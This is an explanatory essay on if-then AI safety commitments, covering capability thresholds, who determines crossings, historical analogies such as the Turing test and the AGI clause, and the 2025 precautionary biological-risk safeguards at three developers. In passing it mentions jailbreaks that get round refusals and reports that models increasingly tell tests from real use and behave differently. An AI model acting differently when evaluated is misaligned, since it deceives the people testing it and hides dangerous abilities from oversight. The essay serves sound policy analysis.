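# Disputed capability thresholds and the reliability of if-then AI safety commitments

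## How an if-then safety commitment works and where it can be disputed

An if-then commitment is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer to take a stated protective step if one of its models reaches a stated level of dangerous ability. That level is called a capability threshold, and the formal decision about whether a model has reached it is called a determination. The best-known commitments of this kind come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each company publishes its own in a frontier safety framework.

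In the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual example. A developer promises that if a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, the developer will strengthen its security, restrict the model's deployment, and monitor use in real time. These measures do not apply to models without that ability.

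Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through the biological case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Some biological weapons require neither a large budget nor hard-to-get materials, but most people lack the skill to make them. Karnofsky cites an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from its published genome. That number might rise a great deal if a model could advise beginners as an expert would, for instance by diagnosing a failed step from a photograph. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users can get around the refusals with jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its own rules. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove the refusals altogether. The promise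 therefore covers both how people use the model and how the company guards it.

An if-then commitment takes effect only if someone decides that its condition has been met. People inside and outside the companies have repeatedly disputed that decision since 2025, partly because of how the companies designed the commitments.

### Origins, 2023 to 2024

In September 2023 ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the proposal that gave if-then commitments their form. It lists five components: limits (the observations that would make it unsafe to go on), protections, evaluation, response (including a readiness to pause), and accountability, which covers both outside scrutiny and how a company changes its own policy. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought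 worry was premature, since development would stop only where tests found danger. The argument depended on the tests being accurate enough, a condition METR stated in brackets. A month later, after complaints from readers, METR edited the text to clarify that it did not regard such policies as a substitute for regulation.

A week earlier, on 19 September, Anthropic (2023) had put its first Responsible Scaling Policy into effect, drawing on METR's work in progress. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards modelled on the US rules for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2. ASL-3 would apply to a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised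 to pause training if a model's abilities advanced beyond the safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. The company would release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or lower. OpenAI described the thresholds as speculative. A 2025 revision kept only the high and critical grades.

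Karnofsky's 2024 paper is the fullest early argument for the approach. Someone who expects dangerous models soon and someone who expects them never can both accept the same conditional promise, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond testing. The promise also gives test designers a definite target and companies a date to plan towards, and it lets everyone try out rules before a legislature writes them into law. Karnofsky acknowledged that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that it would probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous ability. A further difficulty is that people who sign the same promise while disagreeing about whether a dangerous model is coming will later have to agree on what counts as evidence that it has arrived.

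Governments took up if-then commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to assess whether a model had breached them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below them. Home governments were to have a say in defining the thresholds "as appropriate", while the companies were responsible for the assessment. Four more companies signed later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

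### From threshold to response

OpenAI's threshold for biology shows what a company has to decide. The *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) rates a model High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. "Counterfactual" means that only help beyond what the person could have got anyway counts. This extra help is generally called uplift, and OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. A model's refusals do not lower its rating at this stage, because the threshold concerns what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses.

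In the ideal test, which nobody can run, testers would recruit capable people without special training, give half of them the model and the other half only ordinary resources, tell both groups to make and release a weapon, and count the successes. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper describes a series of substitutes, from laboratory work on a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties down to written questions about biology. The cheapest tests, such as the written questions, are the most common, and they are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is therefore unlikely to be much use to a would-be attacker, but testers learn less from a good result, because a model that can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to get a beginner through it.

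Testing also takes time, and a model in training keeps improving while it is tested, so Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin. The policy measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without any improvement in methods. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and designed the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the amount needed to reach the dangerous level. A model just below the trigger could then increase its effective compute fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of about 1.5 short of that level. The calculation assumes that dangerous abilities grow smoothly with effective compute and that the testers placed the trigger correctly.

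Test results inform the decision but do not settle it. OpenAI runs automated tests and chooses in advance which scores count as warning signs. If a model reaches those scores, the company can order slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or trials by outside experts. The decision is then a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

When the evidence about a model's capabilities is inconclusive, whether safeguards apply depends on the commitment's standard of proof. Under a rule-in standard, safeguards apply only once the developer has shown that the model has reached the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, they apply unless the developer can show that the model is below it.

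The tests fit a rule-out standard better. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, acknowledges that some tests can help rule out a crossing but that a high score does not establish one. It adds that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025. This practice, called precautionary activation, applies a threshold's safeguards without a finding that the model has reached it. The wording has since become familiar. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, says the company could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model named Astra. But OpenAI describes the practice as its own caution, and its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has no rule requiring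 it to treat a model as over a threshold when in doubt.

Once a company has made its determination, the framework fixes the response, at least in outline. A High rating at OpenAI means that the company must have safeguards against misuse and tighter security in place before release. A Critical rating also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a test triggered and the next level's security measures were ready, the company would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause and study the model. A model close to the danger level would stay paused until the measures existed. If a model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of security would consider deleting them. If Anthropic concluded that the test had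 been too cautious, it would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

### Who makes the determination

At all three companies the decision is an internal one.

| Company | Who makes the determination |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy as revised in October 2024 |
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses the model's level; the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision |
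| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve the response once a model sets off an early warning (framework of February 2025) |

The testing protocol in Anthropic's original 2023 policy did not specify who would decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The policy did create the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who reports quarterly to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that is part of the company's governance.

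OpenAI describes its chain of authority in the most detail, and much of that authority rests with the chief executive. He or his delegate appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, may reject its recommendations, and may decide without it. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI judges that a model warrants deeper study, it brings in outside testers if suitable ones are available. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model, and no standard outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

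Much the same people and bodies that make determinations also decide on amendments. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the board to approve any change after consulting the Trust, and the company had to publish a change before acting on it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his delegate decides. Companies have amended their frameworks often, and later versions differ considerably from the first.

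### Four points of dispute

People can disagree about what the words of the threshold mean, whether the tests measure the ability, how the developer must respond, and whether the developer may change the rule.

The biology thresholds that METR compares show the wording problem. OpenAI's High threshold concerns help in creating a threat. Anthropic's comparable threshold, in the version current in 2025, concerns help in creating or obtaining a weapon and also deploying it. A model that could help a student grow a pathogen but not spread it might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's definition instead refers to extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. None of the three definitions states how much help is enough. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper is more exact, suggesting an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000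 and six months, and a chance of success above 10 per cent, but it leaves open how much damage would count as catastrophic.

Even people who agree on a threshold's wording may doubt the test results, which can understate or overstate what a model can do. A low score may reflect poor elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, the model beat its predecessor on one biology test but did worse on some tests of biological design, and Anthropic took the worse results as a hint of poor elicitation. A high score may come from memory if similar questions were in the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

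Even when nobody disputes a model's capability rating, the required response can be unclear. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it does not quantify the risk that may remain, and its list of possible safeguards is illustrative. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, described levels of security and deployment controls but did not tie them to particular thresholds, so the company would choose case by case. Under such a framework, a critic can accept the rating but argue that the company has not done what the rating requires, and the text may not be precise enough to settle the disagreement.

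The last kind of dispute concerns the promise itself, which its designers never meant to be unconditional. METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue past its own limits if rivals were pressing ahead and every other remedy had failed, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe, and did not accept the dangers of other companies' models as a justification for its own being dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 policy, by contrast, allows it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully adding to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.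 OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

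## Earlier disputed milestones: the Turing test, the AGI clause and the Greek default

People argued about whether agreed thresholds had been crossed long before AI developers wrote safety frameworks. Who had the power to decide varied. Anyone could stage a Turing test and announce the result. OpenAI could at first declare on its own that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would release it from parts of its contract with Microsoft. When Greece cut its debts in 2012, a standing committee of banks and investors decided whether insurance on those debts had to pay, and its decision bound both buyers and sellers of the insurance.

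### The Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a woman and a man who pretends to be her, and tries to tell them apart. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. He also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a more personal version of the game, points out that this figure was a forecast and not part of the criterion.

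In June 2014, the University of Reading used the forecast as the pass mark for a contest it organised at the Royal Society in London. According to the university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passed if people mistook it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations. Each of the 30 judges questioned five programs in turn, each alongside a different hidden human. The program Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, scored 33 per cent, and the university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

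In *Can machines think?*, Warwick and Shah (2015), two of the organisers, explained that they had derived the rule from Turing's 70 per cent sentence. They restated it "more simply" as a requirement that interrogators fail to make the right identification more than 30 per cent of the time. Judges could also mark a player as "unsure", which counted in the machine's favour. Twenty judges correctly identified Eugene as a machine and ten did not. If one more judge had identified it, the score would have been exactly 30 per cent and the program would have failed. *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, a post on the organisers' blog, gives the program's earlier scores as 25 per cent in 2008 and 29.17 per cent in 2012. With a pass mark of 29 per cent, the program would have passed two years earlier, in 2012.

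Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, rejected the claim in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. He argued that Turing had never set a 30 per cent boundary and would have wanted much longer conversations before crediting a machine with human-level intelligence. The program also posed as a young foreigner, which excused its limited replies. Even by a 30 per cent standard, the milestone was not new, because a chatbot named PARRY had convinced 48 per cent of psychiatrists in 1972 that it was a person with schizophrenia.

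The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the judges Eugene had fooled as "unsophisticated". The thirty judges included an actor and a member of the House of Lords. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, Aaronson asked an online version of the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, and Eugene replied that it could not choose at the moment. It put the number of a camel's legs at "something between 2 and 4". A judge who asked such questions would have exposed it at once. The organisers could answer this by citing Turing, whose wording was loose enough for both sides to use. Warwick and Shah also quote him as wanting a jury "who should not be expert about machines".

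The contest had an independent adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham. Two members of RoboLaw, an EU-funded project that had helped to organise the event, supported him. But an adjudicator can only check that a contest followed its rule, and the critics objected to the rule itself. No body had the authority to settle that objection. Aaronson quotes Vladimir Veselov, one of Eugene's creators, as conceding that there had been "no scientific breakthrough".

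A much more careful trial followed in 2025, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Interrogators chatted for up to five minutes with a human and a machine side by side, then chose which was the human. They could not answer "unsure", so guessing would be right half the time, and the researchers set the pass mark at 50 per cent. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in studies, and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received a prompt telling them to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Others were given only some background information and told that they were in a Turing test and should pass as human. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

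The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

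With its persona, GPT-4.5 passes under any of the proposed marks and with either group of judges. Whether other entries pass depends on the mark and the judges. GPT-4.5 without a persona falls well short of 50 per cent overall, but it would have passed at the Royal Society, where 30 per cent was enough. GPT-4.5 and Llama without personas reach 30 per cent with Prolific participants but not with students. The students may have done better because they could ask about campus life and local slang.

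The statistical criterion for passing is also open to dispute. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its score is not significantly below 50 per cent, so Llama passed among students with 45 per cent. Passing this way is easier in a small study, which may fail to detect a real difference. The researchers guarded against this by checking that interrogators could reliably spot ELIZA. GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50 per cent in both groups, so its pass did not depend on a failure to detect a difference. They also repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 had been discontinued. GPT-5 scored 59 per cent and Llama scored 56.

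Small samples are a more serious problem in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a model passed the test in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and three undecided. The difference between correct and incorrect verdicts was close to zero, which met the preregistered criterion. With so few games, the judges could have been fairly skilled without the test showing it. Under the 2014 rule, the undecided judges would have counted as fooled, and the model would have scored 53 per cent.

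Jones and Bergen met most of the procedural complaints that critics had made in 2014, and the argument moved on to what a pass means. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a player was human. The researchers therefore suggest that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, and Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that it increasingly does so. Turing had chosen the game as a stand-in for thinking, but by the time machines could win it, the people running it no longer regarded it as a direct test of intelligence. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also stand-ins, so a developer whose model passes one can likewise argue that it does not measure the capability directly.

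### The AGI clause

The Turing test had little practical importance, but far more money depended on the meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring that it had achieved AGI, and until October 2025 it alone could decide when that had happened (Fortune, 2025). By then Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in the company.

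The contract offered little protection against a self-serving decision. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports the wording of the 2019 agreement, which became public as a trial exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The agreement defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It did not specify how to count kinds of work, which humans to compare, or what test to use. A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial measure. Willison cites press reports that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A sum of money is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but unless the money had already come in, someone would still have had to estimate whether the systems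 could generate it.

In October 2025 the companies renegotiated. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) sets out the new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, also ran until AGI. Its rights to use OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived.

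The panel gave Microsoft some protection against a premature declaration, but it was a weaker check than the word "independent" suggests because the two companies were to appoint it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, they had not disclosed who would sit on it or what criteria it would use. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition of AGI. Under the published terms, the panel would also start work only after OpenAI declared AGI, and the announcement described no way for it to act if OpenAI built AGI and kept quiet. That gap mattered little in this contract because OpenAI had reasons to declare. Under a safety framework, a developer has an incentive not to declare, because a declaration brings costs and delays. A panel that could only review declarations would therefore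 miss the more likely error, a failure to declare.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusivity. OpenAI did not mention AGI or the panel in the announcement. Willison reads the new wording as the end of the AGI clause, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

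OpenAI had not publicly declared AGI by then, so nobody learned whether Microsoft would have accepted a verdict against it. The companies never settled what AGI was. They replaced the AGI condition with dates and a cap, which made what each would pay and receive more predictable. A safety commitment cannot replace its threshold with a date so easily, because safeguards have to match a model's capabilities, and nobody knows in advance when a model will gain them.

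### The Greek default

A credit default swap is a form of insurance on debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as a default or certain kinds of restructuring. Large sums can depend on whether a borrower's difficulties fit the contract's definition. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body, wrote the standard definitions, and regional Determinations Committees apply them to each case.

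The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had fifteen voting members in 2012, made up of ten banks that dealt in the swaps and five investment firms. A binding answer needed 80 per cent of the votes, or twelve of the fifteen. If the committee fell short, the question went to a panel of outside reviewers. ISDA served only as secretary. The notice published by Mondo Visione shows that the process began when someone submitted a question, which the committee then accepted and set a time to decide.

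In early 2012 Greece was asking private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. Under ISDA's 2003 definitions, such a loss could trigger the swaps if Greece forced it on every holder, but not if the exchange was voluntary. On 1 March the committee considered two questions and unanimously answered no to both. One was about bonds that Greece had acquired from the European Central Bank and some national central banks before it passed new legislation on its debt. The committee had to decide whether this had pushed other bondholders behind the central banks in a way that counted as a restructuring. ForexLive reported that the committee also noted that the situation was still evolving and that new facts could lead to a payout later.

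Eight days later, on 9 March, ISDA (2012) announced that the committee had unanimously found a restructuring credit event. By then Greece had invoked collective action clauses, which allow a sufficient majority of bondholders to bind the rest, and so forced the exchange on investors who had refused it. The law firm Reed Smith (2012) explained that once Greece had used the clauses, the bondholders' loss was no longer voluntary. The decision triggered swaps worth $3.2 billion, according to GlobalCapital's *ISDA Confirms Greece Credit Event; USD3.2 Bln In CDS Triggered*, and the committee scheduled an auction for 19 March to determine how much the sellers owed. The auction went ahead and the sellers paid.

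After the first decision, critics complained that the committee's members traded the contracts they ruled on. A bank that had sold more protection on Greece than it had bought would save money if the committee answered no. The complaint was fair, since the rules let firms vote even if they had a position, and outsiders could not see how much each firm might gain or lose. Still, the committee reached opposite answers within eight days by applying the same definition to different facts, and the second answer cost the sellers money. Both votes were unanimous, although the firms did not all have the same interests.

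The sellers had little choice but to accept the result, because their contracts had bound them in advance to the committee's decisions. The committee also faced an easier question than an AI developer does. Greece's use of the clauses was a public legal act with a date, whereas a model's ability to help with a weapon has to be inferred from tests. Under the committee's voting rule, the ten banks could not reach twelve votes without at least two of the investment firms. Such a rule would be just as useful where the evidence is harder to interpret. OpenAI's chief executive needs no vote from anyone outside the company when it decides whether a model is High or Critical.

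## Claude Opus 4 and the biological weapons threshold in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had never applied to a model before. It had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer rule out the need for them and was adding them as a precaution. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both taken much the same position on their own models.

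### The threshold and the decision

In the activation report, Anthropic places the threshold at the ability to "significantly assist" people "with basic STEM backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the model's system card, which describes its testing, Anthropic instead refers to helping such people "create/obtain and deploy" the weapons. The difference matters because Opus 4 turned out to be strong at some stages of the work and weak at others. Good help with one stage could be enough to meet the "or" wording, while the "and" wording would require the model to be useful from beginning to end.

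Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold to need only ordinary safeguards, but it had also seen some improvement on weapons-related tests. Before it had the results for its next most advanced model, it therefore decided to protect that model under ASL-3, whether or not it had established that this was necessary. The company wanted the safeguards to be ready before they became compulsory, and it expected to learn from running them.

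The main new safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers and block a narrow class of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for reported jailbreaks. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, under a security standard it had revised shortly before the activation.

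In its announcement, Anthropic described its policy as requiring stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Under this rule-out standard, Anthropic had to activate the safeguards if it could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Yet it presented the activation as a cautious choice that the policy allowed. Unlike a voluntary precaution, which a company can drop at any time, a required one must stay in place until the company has shown that the model does not need it. Anthropic said that it might return to ASL-2 if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

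Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". But he said the company felt the model was close enough to the threshold to "bias towards caution".

### What the tests showed

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from an uplift trial. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, marked the plans against a list of the key steps.

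The control group scored 25 per cent on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42 per cent. Anthropic measured uplift as a multiple of the control score. Its threat analysis had suggested that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while uplift of five times or more would add significant risk.

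The trial was one of several tests, and they did not all point the same way.

| Test | Level set by Anthropic | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon acquisition plan | Acceptable up to 2.8×; alarming from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.72 | 0.635 |
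| Questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

On the acquisition trial, Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, the limit of what Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged the result too close to rule out a crossing. That was reasonable given how imprecise the figure was. The average scores for the control and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the multiple could range from about 1.3 to 6.3 at the extremes. The result also depended on the marking scheme. Anthropic had first reported uplift of about 2.1 times for Sonnet 3.7, according to the post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, but the figure fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated scheme. That change is about twice the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit.

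The alarming level, a fivefold uplift, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, noticed that five times the control score of 25 per cent is 125 per cent. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100 per cent. If they could not, the largest possible uplift was fourfold. Anthropic also gave an alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups, a model would have needed 105 per cent. On that reading, and with scores capped at 100 per cent, the trial could not have shown that a model was dangerous, though it could still help to clear one.

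Anthropic filled much of the gap with expert judgment. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days trying to get weapons-related help from the models. Anthropic set no pass mark but asked them to report whether releasing a model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They found substantially more risk from Opus 4 at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, although it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the uplift trial also made critical mistakes. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

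Anthropic was less cautious about Sonnet 4, which it released under ASL-2. The model scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic said the model remained below the level that would confirm it had crossed the threshold. It had other reasons for clearing Sonnet 4, including that the model performed similarly to Sonnet 3.7 in Deloitte's expert testing, but the company's trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, objected to Anthropic's reasoning in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but that a model weaker than Opus 4 could still be dangerous. He also called the uplift levels "absurd" and complained that Anthropic mostly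 did not explain which tests had determined its conclusion.

Ho and Berg were more sympathetic. They found no strong evidence that the models of the time could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Written tests largely miss the manual skill acquired in a laboratory, and they provide little evidence about whether an attacker could obtain equipment. But these weaknesses also meant that nobody could rule out the danger, and Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. They thought that answering the sceptics would probably require studies in real laboratories, and that even those might not settle the question.

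### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) conceded that the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It argued that OpenAI's previous models had already been close to High, and that several improvements since then, though each might look minor, could together push a model over the threshold. This is a good answer to the problem with comparing each new model only with the one before it, which is that a series of small improvements can cross a threshold without any single release appearing to do so.

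The test scores would not have required OpenAI to treat ChatGPT agent as having reached its biological risk threshold. The model performed much like the earlier o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, according to the post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*. It did worse than the median expert at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it was better than o3 at searching the scientific literature. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on such searches. It answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a version that would not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, and the experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills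 and critical judgment. Some of the model's mistakes could have set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

OpenAI also tested novices directly, but the test could not answer the question about the threshold. Contractors with backgrounds in science or technology, but not biology, took timed quizzes on producing anthrax or the plant toxin abrin, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any AI model. On anthrax they averaged 36.9 per cent with the agent and 37.8 per cent without it. On abrin they averaged 50.5 per cent with it and 44.7 per cent without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. The participants also used a pre-release version with safeguards on. The result gives some reassurance about the product with its safeguards, but OpenAI does not take safeguards into account in its High rating.

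OpenAI's framework had no rule for doubtful cases, so applying a rule-out standard was its own choice. ChatGPT agent would not have counted as High if OpenAI had waited for proof. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the choice as a model for other developers.

Google DeepMind calls its danger levels critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold on its tests to warn that a model is approaching one. The relevant level was the ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", making that person substantially more able to cause mass casualties. On 1 August, Google DeepMind announced in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the new model had reached the alert threshold. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had also reached the critical level. Because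 it could not rule that out, it released Deep Think with additional safeguards.

Here too, expert opinion mattered more than scores. Google DeepMind asked eight of its own experts and seven from outside to work through attack scenarios and estimate how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model, but estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages. The company cited this assessment and the model's general abilities as the main reasons for its finding.

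The three companies therefore acted similarly under different rules. Only Anthropic had published a rule-out standard, which would have obliged it to add safeguards if it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, though it described activating them as voluntary. OpenAI had discretion and used it cautiously. Google DeepMind found that its model had reached the alert threshold and applied rule-out reasoning to the critical level above it.

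### Why a small chance can be enough

A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold can err by applying safeguards the model does not need or by leaving out safeguards it does need. Rule-out reasoning makes sense if the second mistake is much worse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that unnecessary safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, while leaving safeguards off when the model has crossed the threshold causes a loss of 50. If *p* is the probability that the model has crossed, the expected loss is 1 − *p* with safeguards on and 50*p* with them off. The two are equal when *p* is 1/51, or just under 2 per cent, and above that point the safeguards are worth having.

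| Chance of a crossing | Expected cost with safeguards | Expected cost without |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 5.00 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 20.00 |
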